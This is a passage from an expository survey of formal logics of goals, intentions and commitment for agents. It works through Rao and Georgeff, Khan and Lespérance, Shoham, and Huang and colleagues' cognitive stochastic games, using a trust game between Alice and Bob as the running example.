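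The same links have a stranger effect on the other two buyers. A blindly committed buyer has to keep her intention after the fire. Since she can intend only what she believes is possible, she can't believe the news. A single-minded buyer has to keep her intention to buy the corner house as long as she thinks she can fulfil it. Since she can't intend what she doesn't want, she can't stop wanting that house when the nicer one comes up. Rao and Georgeff accept this, and describe a single-minded agent as committed to her goals. So goals limit what an agent can intend, but an intention can also keep an agent from dropping a goal.

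Rao and Georgeff also prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that she has succeeded. Under her commitment rule, she must either come to believe this or keep the intention for ever, and another axiom rules out the second by requiring every intention to end eventually. Rao and Georgeff concede that the result holds whether or not she acts on her intentions. This is close to the complaint about Cohen and Levesque, that an agent can succeed by persistence alone. A later, more informative theorem shows that a single-minded agent will come to believe that she has succeeded if she does only what she intends and if each action preserves her belief that success is still possible. If her beliefs are also true, she really will succeed.

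Rao and Georgeff can describe a fickle agent because their definition of intention doesn't include the rules of commitment. The patient who abandoned her appointment on a whim did intend to keep it, but followed none of the three rules. Rao and Georgeff can also combine the rules, for example in an agent who is open-minded about her ends but single-minded about the means to them. Singh, Rao and Georgeff report general agreement that commitment belongs in the way agents revise their intentions, not in the definition of intention. Rao and Georgeff are reporting support for their own view, so this is hardly neutral, but the fickle patient is a good reason to accept that view.

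### Intentions recomputed from ranked goals

Neither of these logics explains how an agent should choose between conflicting goals, or what happens to her goals over time. Khan and Lespérance (2010) address both questions in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*. Their agent has a list of goals in strict order of priority, and the goals may be inconsistent with one another. She works down the list and keeps each goal if, given what she knows, she can achieve it together with the goals she has already kept. The goals she keeps are her *chosen goals*, which play the part of intentions. The goals she skips stay on the list but become inactive.

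The agent repeats this procedure after every action or event. Khan and Lespérance give the example of someone who wants, in order of priority, to always be rich, to get a PhD at some point, and to always be happy. At first she knows that she can always be both rich and happy, but that she can't combine a PhD with either, and then she goes bankrupt.

| Goal, from highest to lowest priority | Before the bankruptcy | After the bankruptcy |
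|---|---|---|
| Be rich always | intended | inactive, because it is now impossible |
| Get a PhD | inactive, because it conflicts with being rich | intended |
| Be happy always | intended | inactive, because it conflicts with the PhD |

Before the bankruptcy, she keeps wealth, skips the PhD and keeps happiness. Afterwards she has to skip wealth. Nothing now rules out the PhD, so she keeps it, and that rules out happiness. The bankruptcy directly ruled out only wealth, but it changed the status of all three goals.

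The agent still wants happiness, and she could still have it if she gave up on the PhD, but she no longer intends it because something that ranks higher has become available. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that their chosen goals are less persistent than Bratman's intentions for this reason. They describe an ideal agent, who always pursues the best combination of goals open to her and ignores the effort of working it out again. They admit that one could accuse her of wasting resources, and suggest that a later version might reconsider only under specific conditions. An agent with limited time to think would have more reason to keep intending happiness, at least for a while.

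On this account, as on Cohen and Levesque's, intentions follow from goals. But here, two agents with the same ranked goals and the same knowledge always have the same intentions, whatever they do later. The definition therefore avoids the problem of the patient who changed her mind on Thursday.

In Khan and Lespérance's logic, an agent's chosen goals include everything she knows to be inevitable and everything that follows from her goals and that knowledge together. The dentist's patient chooses to have a filling and knows that fillings hurt, so pain is one of her chosen goals. Khan and Lespérance therefore distinguish *primary* chosen goals, which come from a single active item on her list. The item "have a filling" covers every future in which she has one, including painless futures that she knows can't happen, so pain isn't a primary chosen goal. Rao and Georgeff's additional goal trees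 work in much the same way.

### Goals can change too

The bankruptcy changed the agent's intentions but not her list of goals or their order. This fits Huang and colleagues' model, where goals are usually static and intentions vary. But Khan and Lespérance also let the list change. An agent can *drop* a goal or *adopt* one at any level, which pushes every goal already at or below that level down by one.

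If the agent drops the goal of getting a PhD after the bankruptcy, she works down the list again, skips wealth because it is still impossible, and reaches happiness, which no longer conflicts with anything, so she once again intends it. If she had instead adopted a new goal at the top of the list, she would have intended it whenever it was achievable, even if it conflicted with everything she intended before. Proposals like these make goals nearly as changeable as intentions, but intentions remain distinct because they are chosen goals, which, unlike goals in general, can't conflict with one another.

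In *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022), an agent's goals change when another agent makes a request. One of the agents is a rescue drone that starts with two goals, to reach a destination and to visit a particular place on the way. A controller can give the drone more goals this way, and Khan assumes that the drone always cooperates. He leaves out actions for adopting and dropping goals at will because his example doesn't need them.

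An agent's goals can change and still be goals. Keeping them fixed in a model is a simplifying assumption, which is reasonable for attitudes like selflessness over a short interaction but less so for a career.

### Intentions as stored actions

Most of the intentions so far have been about outcomes, such as having a filling. Some logicians instead keep a record of the actions an agent is committed to. Meyer and colleagues describe a logic called KARO, in which each agent has an *agenda* of actions. A goal is something the agent desires that isn't true yet and that she can achieve by some sequence of actions. She can put an action on her agenda only if she knows that she can do it and that it would lead to one of her goals. She can remove it only when it no longer serves any such purpose. This gives her commitments some persistence without any reference to the rest of her life, and Meyer and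 colleagues argue that it makes persistence easier to compute.

In 2009, Yoav Shoham proposed treating an agent's intentions as a database. A planner works out what the agent should do and enters each planned action in the database together with a time. A second database contains the agent's beliefs, and the theory describes how to keep the two consistent as plans and information change. Shoham, Thomas Icard and Eric Pacuit formalized this proposal the following year.

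Suppose someone intends to take the 7 o'clock train to Paris on Saturday. Because of this intention, she may assume that she will be in Paris at lunchtime, and she can book a table. She needn't believe that she will have a ticket, since she may not have thought about tickets yet, but her beliefs must allow for the possibility. If she learns that every train on Saturday is full, she has to remove the journey from the database, along with the belief that she will be in Paris for lunch. Icard, Pacuit and Shoham give general principles for such revisions, modelled on an established theory of belief revision. In 2020 Marc van Zee and colleagues extended the approach to series of revisions. Their agents stay committed to their planned actions as long as they could still carry all of them out together.

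The database view gives the clearest account of how plans restrict one another, because each entry includes a specific action and time. But goals don't appear in either database. Only the planner uses them, so the formal theory can represent that the trip has become impossible, but not that it has become pointless because the friend she was going to visit has moved to Lyon.

### From an intention to an action

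An agent in any of these logics may know exactly what she intends and still have several ways to act on it. Cohen and Levesque require only that she believes some action of hers will bring about the outcome. In Khan and Lespérance's logic, her chosen goals narrow down the futures she aims for, but many different actions may be the first step towards one of those futures.

Rao and Georgeff come closest to giving a rule of behaviour. Under one of their axioms, an agent who intends to do a single basic action next does it, or at least tries to. Meyer and colleagues find even this too strict, since she might prefer to put the action off. The axiom also doesn't cover cases where her intentions leave her more than one action. Rao and Georgeff say that she then can't act intentionally until she has deliberated and chosen, but suggest as an alternative that she might pick one of the intended actions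 arbitrarily.

Singh and colleagues give an example in which even a close look at an agent's intentions doesn't show which action she will take. They represent her intentions by the set of futures she prefers. She can do either of two actions, and both could lead to a future she prefers, depending on what another agent does at the same time. If the other agent makes the wrong move, both actions fail.

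Alice is in a similar position in the trust game. Suppose she intends to finish with at least 10 dollars. She can withhold her money, which guarantees that outcome, or invest it, which works if Bob shares. Her intention is compatible with both actions, and none of these logics assigns a probability to either.

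## Goals and intentions as parts of an agent's state

In the logics above, an agent's attitudes do not determine which action she takes next. Huang and colleagues instead give each intention its own action strategy. They also include the attitudes in the state of the game, so the model can track changes in attitudes as well as actions.

### Cognitive states

Let $Goal_A$ be the set of all the goals agent $A$ could have, and $Int_A$ the set of all its intentions. The agent's *cognitive state* consists of the goals it has now and the one intention it has now. Two functions read these off from a state of the game:

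$$gs_A : S \to \mathcal{P}(Goal_A) \qquad\qquad is_A : S \to Int_A$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(X)$ is the set of all subsets of $X$. So $gs_A$ assigns a set of goals to each state, and $is_A$ assigns a single intention to each state. An agent with three available goals has eight possible goal sets, from the empty set to the set of all three.

The goals in a set may conflict and, unlike those on Khan and Lespérance's list, have no order of priority. The set alone therefore doesn't determine which goals the agent pursues when it can't pursue them all. The agent decides this by adopting one intention rather than another.

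Allowing an agent only one intention at a time looks unrealistic, since most people intend many things at once. A modeller can treat everything a person is committed to as one large intention, but the number of possible intentions then grows quickly. For ten independent commitments, each of which a person might or might not have, the model needs 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible intentions, and dropping a single commitment, such as a dental appointment, counts as adopting a new intention that covers all the others.

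The definition also requires every agent to have an intention in every state. The man who has wanted to learn Portuguese for twenty years but never acted on it must therefore intend something, even if only to carry on as before.

### What Alice and Bob want and intend

For the trust game, Huang and colleagues choose two goals and two intentions for each player:

| | Goals | Intentions |
|---|---|---|
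| Alice | *passive* (keep the cash), *active* (invest it) | *passive*, *active* |
| Bob | *investor* (long-term profit), *opportunist* (short-term profit) | *share*, *keep* |

The four intentions correspond to the four strategies introduced with the game, so Alice invests with probability 0.9 when she has the active intention. For simplicity, Huang and colleagues assume that Alice's intention always matches her goal, so Bob better illustrates the difference between the two. As an investor, he could settle on either of his intentions, depending on what he believes about Alice.

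Each state now has six entries: Alice's last action, Bob's last action, Alice's goals, Bob's goals, Alice's intention and Bob's intention. Suppose an active Alice has invested, and Bob, who is an investor, has just decided to share. The state is then

$$(\textit{invest},\ \bot,\ \{\textit{active}\},\ \{\textit{investor}\},\ \textit{active},\ \textit{share}).$$

The symbol $\bot$ stands for waiting when used as an action, but it can also appear among the attitudes, where it means that a player hasn't decided yet. Bob has no intention until Alice has moved. The definition would give him one from the start, so the example is slightly looser than the definition.

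### Acting and changing one's mind

The game can now move from one state to another in two ways. In a *temporal transition*, the agents act and the outside world changes, as in an ordinary stochastic game. In a *cognitive transition*, one agent replaces its goal set or its intention, and the rest of the state stays the same.

Cognitive transitions are simpler than temporal ones in two respects. Only one agent changes its mind in a cognitive transition, whereas all the agents act together in a temporal one. Adopting an intention also always succeeds, whereas actions can have random results.

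A run of the game is a sequence of states linked by transitions of either kind. Here is one in which both players end with 20 dollars:

| What happens | Transition | Alice's goal and intention | Bob's goal | Bob's intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game starts | | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled |
| Alice becomes active | cognitive | active | unsettled | unsettled |
| Bob becomes an investor | cognitive | active | investor | unsettled |
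| Alice invests | temporal | active | investor | unsettled |
| Bob decides to share | cognitive | active | investor | share |
| Bob shares | temporal | active | investor | share |

Huang and colleagues admit that it may seem unnatural for the players to pick their goals at the start of play. A more realistic version would have a separate starting state for each combination of goals, but they say their version fits the formalism better and loses no generality.

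The basic idea is that an agent reasons before it acts, so a cognitive transition comes before each temporal one. However, the definition of a run also allows agents to change their minds at any time, several times in a row or not at all. The table uses a fixed order to keep the example simple.

The table also simplifies its second row, where Alice's goal and intention change together. Strictly, this takes two cognitive transitions, and Huang and colleagues recommend changing the goal first. The agent then has new goals and an old intention for one state. If a passive Alice became active and had to move in that state, she would still invest with probability only 0.3, because her intention would still be the passive one.

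### What an agent may adopt and what it would adopt

Two layers of rules govern changes of mind. The first consists of the *legal functions*, which determine the goal sets and intentions an agent may adopt in a given state. The second is the agent's *cognitive strategy*, which determines what it would adopt, and with what probability. Huang (2017), in *Verification of Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, a talk about this model and other work, gives the functions these types, with slightly different symbols:

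$$\omega^g_A : S \to \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{P}(Goal_A)) \qquad\qquad \omega^i_A : S \to \mathcal{P}(Int_A)$$

$$\pi^g_A : H \to \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{P}(Goal_A)) \qquad\qquad \pi^i_A : H \to \mathcal{D}(Int_A)$$

$H$ is the set of histories, which now include cognitive transitions, and $\mathcal{D}(X)$ is the set of probability distributions over $X$. In words:

- The legal goal function $\omega^g_A$ takes a state and returns the goal sets that $A$ may adopt there. It needs two $\mathcal{P}$s because it returns a set whose members are themselves sets of goals.
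- The legal intention function $\omega^i_A$ takes a state and returns the intentions that $A$ may adopt there.
- The goal strategy $\pi^g_A$ takes a history and returns a probability for each goal set.
- The intention strategy $\pi^i_A$ takes a history and returns a probability for each intention.

The only link between the layers is that a strategy must give zero probability to anything that isn't legal. An intention is *possible* if the agent would adopt it with positive probability, so every possible intention is legal, but a legal intention need not be possible. For example, a vegetarian in a restaurant is allowed to order anything on the menu, so every dish is legal, but only the dishes without meat are possible.

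Huang and colleagues suggest using the legal functions for constraints that come from the application. In the trust game, for instance, the general definition would let a player have neither goal, either one, or both. The legal goal functions require exactly one, so Bob can't be an investor and an opportunist at once.

Once Alice has invested, both of Bob's intentions are legal, whatever his goal. His strategy then narrows them down:

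| Bob's goal | Legal intentions | Possible intentions |
|---|---|---|
| investor | share, keep | share |
| opportunist | share, keep | keep |

Huang and colleagues assume that if an agent can't tell two states apart, every agent has the same legal changes of mind in both. Alice can't see whether Bob is an investor or an opportunist, so his legal intentions must be the same in both cases. A modeller therefore can't express the opportunist's character by making it illegal for him to share. An agent's hidden goals can affect its choice of intention only through its strategy. The match between Alice's goal and her intention must also come from her strategy, since Bob can't see her goal.

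Huang and colleagues define logical operators that use the two layers separately. $\mathbb{C}_{Bob}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ would hold after at least one *legal* change of Bob's intention, and $\mathbb{I}_{Bob}\,\varphi$ means it would hold after every *possible* one. Let $\varphi$ be the statement that Bob won't keep the money on his next move. If he is an opportunist and Alice has just invested, $\mathbb{C}_{Bob}\,\varphi$ is true and $\mathbb{I}_{Bob}\,\varphi$ is false, because he could share but won't. If he is an investor, both are true.

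The definition of a run requires only that each change of mind be legal. A run in which the opportunist decides to share is therefore a run of the game, but it has probability zero under his strategy.

### One game for each combination of attitudes

Because agents can change their minds at any time, Huang and colleagues suggest also picturing the model as a collection of ordinary stochastic games, one for each combination of attitudes the agents might have. The games have the same situations, actions and rules for what follows from each action, but differ in how the agents behave. Play stays within the current game when the agents act, and moves to the corresponding point in another game when one of them changes its mind.

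Suppose Alice and Bob play many rounds, and Alice starts out passive. For the first three rounds, they play games where she invests 30% of the time. Then she changes her mind, and from the fourth round they play games where she invests 90% of the time. The money on the table is the same just before and after the switch.

In the trust game, each player has four possible goal sets and two possible intentions, which makes eight cognitive states per player and 8 × 8 = 64 games. Only four of each player's cognitive states are legal, which leaves 16 games. If Alice's intention matches her goal, and Bob shares when he is an investor and keeps when he isn't, only four of these can still occur by the time Bob moves. The full set of 64 games has only four patterns of play, one for each pair of intentions, because games that differ only in the players' goals play out the same way.

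For each situation, the model needs a state for every combination of goals and intentions. Otherwise an agent might change its mind and have no state to move to. Huang and colleagues often impose such a requirement, and note that it isn't trivial because the agents may be unable to reach some of these states by acting.

Splitting the model up allows standard methods to be applied to each game separately, but a calculation within one game ignores future changes of mind. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that everyone keeps their present attitudes when they calculate the probability of a future event. Suppose Bob currently intends to share, but will switch to keeping the money as soon as he begins to doubt that Alice is active. The probability that he ever keeps it, calculated within the present game, is zero. This is correct as a description of what his present intention would lead to,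 but it could be a bad forecast of what he will do over twenty rounds.

### Whether goals are static

Huang and colleagues call goals "usually static" and independent of external factors, but their definitions require neither property. A goal strategy takes the whole history as input, including what other agents have done, so an agent's goals can respond to events just as its intentions can. In the shorter 2017 version of the paper, Huang and colleagues don't call goals static, and they list the ability to capture changes in personal goals among the framework's strengths.

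The goals are fixed only in the trust game. Huang and colleagues define no goal strategies for Alice and Bob because they treat the goals in this example as attitudes the players either have or lack, not ones they choose as they go along. Letting the goals change would be easy. For example, Bob could start a series of rounds as an opportunist, notice that Alice comes back whenever he shares, and become an investor in a single cognitive transition.

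To give an agent fixed goals in this formalism, the modeller has to leave other goal sets legal and have the agent's own strategy always choose the goals it already has. The modeller can't make every other goal set illegal, because Alice's legal goal sets would then depend on whether she was passive or active, and Bob can't tell those states apart. The legal set can't be empty either, because the goal strategy has to assign its probability to some goal set.

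A harder problem is whether the attitudes that Huang and colleagues have in mind are goals at all. Their general examples are selflessness and risk-taking, which sound more like character traits. We can normally say what would count as achieving a goal and what the agent might do to achieve it, but nothing counts as achieving risk-taking. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob will share. Investing is then worth 12 dollars to her on average, and withholding is worth 10. A bold Alice might invest and a cautious one might withhold. Both want more money, but they differ in how they pursue it.

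Selflessness is closer to a goal, since a selfless person wants other people to do well, but it is better described as a tendency to acquire goals of a certain kind. A selfless Bob who meets Alice wants Alice to do well, and tomorrow he will want the same for someone else. Bob's actual goals in the trust game are about something specific, long-term or short-term profit, though their names, *investor* and *opportunist*, are also names for types of people. An investor shares with Alice because he hopes to profit from later dealings with her. The game can't show whether he gets what he wants, because it ends after one round and the model doesn't include those dealings.

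Traits are static because a trait such as selflessness is never completed. Most goals can be completed, and someone who has finished a PhD or paid off a mortgage no longer has that goal. There are two ways to fit such a goal into the model. The agent can drop it in a cognitive transition after achieving it, but then the agent's goals aren't static. Alternatively, the goal can stay in the set while the intention strategy, which has access to the history, stops taking it into account. This keeps the goals fixed, but someone who already has a degree would still have the goal of getting it, which Cohen and Levesque's definition of an achievement goal rules out.

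Dropping the goal seems better, and it works sensibly when the agent has incomplete information. A cognitive strategy can depend only on what the agent has observed, so an agent drops a goal when it has evidence of success, which may come after the success itself. For example, a student who has passed her final examination but hasn't heard the result still has the goal of passing it.

Huang and colleagues could reply that the model needs only something that outlasts the agent's individual plans and affects which plans it adopts. A trait can do this as well as an aim can, and no definition in the paper depends on what a goal is about. In the 2017 version, Huang and colleagues call goals and intentions "abstract entities". The model also has a place for short-lived aims, because Huang and colleagues describe an intention as a committed plan for achieving "some immediate goal". The aim of catching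 the 7 o'clock train would therefore belong to the intention and disappear with it, and the goal set would contain only what lasts. On this reading, "usually static" is more a rule for classifying attitudes as goals or intentions than a claim about human psychology.

The reply works for a two-move game, where it is reasonable to treat a player's character as fixed. It works less well for a PhD, which takes years and many separate plans, and then ends. Finishing a PhD is neither a trait nor the immediate goal of a single plan, so it has to be added to the goal set and later removed. The formalism allows this, but the modeller has to write the rule for dropping the goal by hand, because a goal in Huang and colleagues' model is only a label with no built-in condition for success. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a goal is a statement that can come true.

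For the same reason, the label "investor" doesn't determine what Bob would do if he learned that Alice was about to leave the country for good. If being an investor means wanting her future business, he no longer has a reason to share with her. If it means being someone who builds relationships, he might share anyway. Both readings are reasonable, and they lead to different intention strategies.

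## Intentions as strategies and the assumption of deterministic behaviour

In Huang and colleagues' model, a goal is only a label, but an intention comes with a rule of behaviour. They assume that agents carry out their intentions through action strategies and that there is a "one-to-one association" between the two, so we can look up Bob's strategy once we know his intention.

### One strategy for each intention

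The pairing gives each intention exactly one strategy, and no two of an agent's intentions share a strategy. We need only the first condition to derive Bob's behaviour from his intention, but it is already a strong requirement. For example, an intention to finish with at least 10 dollars is compatible with both of Alice's actions, so it can't appear in this model until the modeller specifies how likely she is to take each one.

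The requirement that no two intentions share a strategy matters less, but it affects what counts as the same intention. Suppose a man visits his aunt every Sunday, either from affection or to inherit her house. If he would behave the same after every possible history, his intention is the same in both cases, and any difference has to be in his goals. But a strategy also covers histories that never happen, including ones in which the aunt leaves her house to a charity. If he would then stop visiting in one case but not the other, the two cases involve different strategies and so different intentions.

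Not every strategy counts as an intention. Even in the one-round trust game, Alice has infinitely many strategies, one for each probability of investing, but the model gives her only two intentions. The modeller chooses these intentions, and that choice limits the behaviour the model can attribute to her.

A strategy is also much more complete than the plans Bratman had in mind, which people fill in as they go. It assigns probabilities to an agent's actions after every history, even if all she intends so far is to visit Paris in the spring. We could say that she moves through increasingly specific intentions, each with its own strategy. That gives the right sequence of events, but many of the probabilities in the strategy for her first, vague intention will describe what she would probably do without corresponding to anything she has planned.

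### What the assumption fixes and what it leaves random

Huang and colleagues then add the *deterministic behaviour assumption*. A system satisfies it if each agent's cognitive state settles which action the agent selects next, so that each cognitive state comes with a pure strategy. They conclude that every state $s$ of the game has a unique joint action, which we can write $\alpha(s)$. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ when the agents act is then

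$$P(s, s') = T(s, \alpha(s))(s').$$

The assumption is stated in terms of the whole cognitive state, which includes the agent's goals. But the agent's strategy comes from its intention, so changing its goals does not change its next action if its intention and the history of play stay the same.

The assumption of deterministic behaviour makes only the agents' choices certain. The outcomes of those choices can still be random, so the assumption's name can mislead, as can the remark by Huang and colleagues that the transition function "becomes deterministic". Suppose Alice always invests, Bob always shares, and Bob's venture fails one time in five. Both players' behaviour is fully determined, but there is only an 80% chance that each ends with 20 dollars.

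Agents can also change their minds at random. Suppose Alice and Bob play a second round with fresh money, and before that round there is a 10% chance that Bob decides to keep the money. The chance that both rounds end well is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 57.6%. Huang and colleagues calculate the probability of a future event by assuming that everyone keeps their present attitudes, which here gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

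The assumption would allow such a change of mind, because it doesn't cover how agents form their intentions. In the trust game, though, Huang and colleagues make Bob's choice of intention certain, given his goal and what has happened. They think this resembles human thinking more closely than a random choice would, but they don't argue for that view, and the framework doesn't require the choice to be certain.

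### Why the chain may need a memory

If attitudes stay fixed, the formula above makes the game a Markov chain, since the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Huang and colleagues draw this conclusion directly from their assumption. However, they define an action strategy as a rule that takes the whole history as input, so a pure strategy can select different actions after two histories that end in the same state.

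Suppose the game repeats, Alice always invests, and Bob's only intention is to take turns, sharing in the first round, keeping in the second, sharing in the third, and so on. His strategy is pure. When Bob moves, the state records that Alice has just invested, along with everyone's goals and intentions, but not what Bob did last time. The state is therefore the same in every round, and it has no unique next action because Bob shares in some rounds and keeps in others.

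We can repair this by adding Bob's memory to the state. He needs to remember only whether the current round is odd or even, so two copies of each state are enough, and the expanded game is a Markov chain again. If Bob instead keeps the money in every tenth round, we need ten copies. If he shares as long as Alice has invested in at least half of the rounds so far, he must keep a running count that can grow without limit, so no finite number of copies is enough if play never ends. Using whole histories as states always works, but an endless game then has infinitely many states, which affects whether the answers can be computed.

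The memory can instead go into the agent's choice of intention, which can also depend on the history. We could give Bob two simple intentions, to share and to keep, and let him switch after every round. He would behave exactly as before, but the calculated probability that he ever keeps the money differs between the two models. It is 1 if he has a single intention to take turns, and 0 if he switches between two intentions and currently intends to share. The second result is 0 because the calculation leaves out future changes of intention. So the modeller's decision about what counts as one intention can affect the result even when it doesn't change Bob's behaviour.

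### From a range of probabilities to a single number

Before anyone fixes the players' strategies, an outcome in a game has no single probability. It has a lowest and a highest one, depending on which strategies the players use. We can also ask how much one agent can achieve alone. If $\psi$ is an outcome, $\sigma_A$ is agent $A$'s strategy and $\sigma_{-A}$ stands for everyone else's strategies, Huang and colleagues consider two quantities:

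$$\sup_{\sigma_A}\ \inf_{\sigma_{-A}}\ \Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\psi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \inf_{\sigma_A}\ \sup_{\sigma_{-A}}\ \Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\psi)$$

Here "sup" and "inf" mean, roughly, the highest and lowest values available. The left expression is the probability of $\psi$ that $A$ can guarantee even if everyone else tries to prevent $\psi$. The right expression is the probability that $A$ can keep $\psi$ down to even if everyone else tries to bring it about.

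The table applies the left-hand expression to two outcomes of the trust game and compares the results with the case where both players have definite intentions.

| | Both end with 20 dollars | Alice ends with at least 10 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability over all strategies | 0 | 0 |
| Highest probability over all strategies | 1 | 1 |
| What Alice can guarantee | 0 | 1 |
| Alice active, Bob shares | 0.9 | 1 |
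| Alice active, Bob keeps | 0 | 0.1 |

Alice can't guarantee that both end with 20 dollars, because Bob may keep the money. She can guarantee herself at least 10 dollars by withholding.

Proposition 2 in the paper states that, under the deterministic behaviour assumption, the best-case and worst-case probabilities of an outcome all equal its probability under the one combination of strategies that the agents' cognitive states produce. Since there is only one combination to consider, the highest and lowest values over all combinations are the same. This makes the paper's definitions of belief and trust much shorter, since they no longer have to cover every strategy an agent might use.

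The proposition requires each agent to have a single strategy, which need not be pure. Alice randomises in the last two rows of the table, but each entry in those rows is still one number.

But once Alice's strategy is fixed, we can no longer distinguish what she can do from what she will do in the calculation. If she is active and Bob keeps, she has only a 10% chance of ending with at least 10 dollars, although she could have guaranteed this by withholding. Huang and colleagues recover part of the distinction by asking what would happen if an agent adopted a different legal intention. If Bob keeps, Alice's best option is the passive intention, which gives her a 70% chance of keeping her 10 dollars. She still can't guarantee it, because an agent in this model can do only what one of its available intentions allows, and none of them is to withhold for certain.

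### The trust game breaks the strict version

Alice invests with probability 0.3 under one strategy and 0.9 under the other, so her cognitive state doesn't determine her next action. The trust game therefore violates the assumption of deterministic behaviour. Huang and colleagues point this out in a remark just after stating the assumption. They say that a more general version allows randomised strategies, and that their results "can be easily adapted" to it.

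In the general version, an intention fixes the *probability* of each action. Fixed attitudes still give a Markov chain, with memory added where a strategy requires it. The calculations include a factor of 0.3 or 0.9 at Alice's move instead of the strict version's 0 or 1.

Another advantage of the strict version is that we can tell from two successive states which action the agents took. Suppose Alice could pay Bob by cheque or by bank transfer, and both led to the same state. We would know which she had used if her strategy were pure, but not if she chose at random. Huang and colleagues sort histories partly by the actions in them when they define beliefs, so they would need an extra rule for such cases. The trust game avoids this problem because each state records the players' last actions.

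We could also make the trust game satisfy the strict assumption by moving the randomness from Alice's strategies to her choice of intention. She would have two new intentions, one to invest for certain and one to withhold for certain. The probability that she adopts the first would be 0.9 if her goal is the active one and 0.3 if it is the passive one. She would invest as often as before, and each intention would have a pure strategy.

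But this changes what we can infer from her intentions. In the original game, an active Alice would adopt only one intention, which gives at least a 90% chance of investing. In the revised game, both an active and a passive Alice might adopt the intention to withhold, so whichever goal she has, no claim about investing is true under every intention she might adopt. Huang and colleagues advise modellers to keep the choice of intention certain or nearly certain for a closely related reason. The general version of the assumption therefore suits their example better than a strict version that moves the randomness to the choice of intention.

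### Intended actions without probabilities

Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2005) had already connected intentions with strategies in *Intentions and Strategies in Game-Like Scenarios*. They start from a logic of what groups of agents can achieve. Its basic formula, $\langle\!\langle A\rangle\!\rangle\varphi$, means that the group $A$ has a joint plan that guarantees $\varphi$ whatever everyone else does. They add a record of which actions each agent might intend in each state, and assume that agents "only do what they intend".

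They also add an operator for reasoning about suppositions. The formula $(\mathrm{str}_a\,\sigma)\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ would be true if agent $a$ intended to follow strategy $\sigma$. In the trust game, Alice can't guarantee by herself that both players end with 20 dollars. But if we suppose that Bob intends to share, she can guarantee it by investing.

Their own example has three agents who control a rocket and some cargo in London. Agents 1 and 3 can deliver the cargo to Paris if they cooperate. Only agent 3 can refuel the rocket, and its tank is empty. If agent 3 intends never to do anything, the tank stays empty whatever the other two do. Agent 2 also gains the ability to keep the cargo out of the rocket permanently, because the cargo goes in only if more agents try to load it than to unload it, and agent 1 can't outnumber agent 2 without agent 3's help.

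Agent 3's intention doesn't remove any of its physical options. Jamroga and colleagues mark some actions as intended and leave the others in the model, so agent 3 can later adopt a different strategy and refuel the rocket. A new intention replaces the old one. Huang and colleagues also keep all the actions and let agents move between intentions. Some earlier work on commitment deleted the unintended actions, which made every commitment irrevocable.

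A strategy in this logic can allow several actions in the same state, but it assigns no probabilities to them. Alice's active and passive intentions would therefore be identical, since both allow her to invest or withhold. The logic can easily represent an intention that leaves a choice open, though, such as to finish with at least 10 dollars by either of two means. Jamroga and colleagues say they need such strategies for agents who act at random and for cases where we know only part of what an agent intends. Their strategies depend only on the current state, so they also avoid the problem of memory.

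In Huang and colleagues' model, goals help to select an intention, whereas Jamroga and colleagues define goals in terms of intended strategies. By their definition, an outcome is an agent's goal if the agent's strategy guarantees it whatever the others do, and if it wasn't bound to happen anyway. The idle agent 3 therefore has the goal of keeping the rocket in London for ever, even if the agent was just lazy. Jamroga and colleagues call the definition preliminary, since it doesn't deal properly with unwelcome but inevitable consequences. We can't always infer an agent's goals from what its strategy guarantees, which is a good reason to keep goals as a separate part of the model, as Huang and colleagues do.

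### What might happen and what will

In *Semantical Considerations on Some Primitives for Agent Specification*, Munindar Singh uses "deterministic" in a different sense. He calls a model *weakly deterministic* if the physical state of the world fixes the range of possible futures. Which of these futures happens depends on what the agents intend and how they act on their intentions.

Suppose a household robot is in a cold room with the window shut. It can turn the heating on or leave it off, and another agent can open the window. These possibilities are the same whether or not the robot intends to warm the room. Its intention affects only which possible future becomes real.

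This is compatible with the deterministic behaviour assumption, but the two conditions constrain different things:

| | Settled by | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Weak determinism | the physical state | everything that might happen next |
| Deterministic behaviour assumption | the agent's cognitive state | the action the agent selects next |

Huang and colleagues' collection of games respects weak determinism, because the games differ only in how the agents behave.

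Singh explains why he insists on this separation in *Intentions*, a chapter of his 1994 book. He rejects the intuitive rule that an agent can perform only actions that might help to fulfil its current strategy, because it breaks weak determinism. Under that rule, someone who decided to go to a concert on Friday would immediately become *unable* to have dinner with her sister instead, when we should say only that she won't. Proposition 2 has a similar effect within any one of Huang and colleagues' games, because it makes an agent's ability and its actual behaviour the same number. The games avoid Singh's objection only because an agent can move from one to another by changing its intention.

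For Singh, an intention also narrows an agent's choice of actions, but not always to one. If some action is sure to keep the agent on an intended course, though, the agent performs that action or another equally sure one. He uses this rule and one other to prove that an agent will succeed if it intends something, knows how to achieve it, keeps the intention for long enough and acts on it sensibly. In this theorem, acting on an intention is a separate condition that an agent might fail to meet, whereas Huang and colleagues include it in the definition of an intention.

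### Games that reward unpredictability

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. Ann wins a dollar from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins a dollar from Ann if they differ. If Ann shows heads with probability *p*, and Ben knows *p*, his best chance of winning is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Ann should therefore show heads exactly half the time, which makes his chance as small as possible. A player whose mental state determines her next move therefore seems to be at a disadvantage.

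But Ben can't see Ann's cognitive state. Before each round, she can adopt an intention to show either heads or tails, each with probability one half, and then carry it out with certainty. She satisfies the strict assumption, and Ben can't win more than half the time even if he knows exactly how she chooses. The assumption therefore allows agents to be unpredictable to others, but requires any randomness to enter when they adopt an intention.

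This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it describes long games oddly. Over a hundred rounds, Ann must either choose an intention before each round or choose a complete list of moves at the start, and the second option requires 2<sup>100</sup> possible intentions, one for each list. Most people would say that she has one intention throughout, to play at random, and only the general version of the assumption can represent this directly. It is better to treat purity as a convenience that a modeller can give up when an agent has a reason to randomise.

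### Several errands at once

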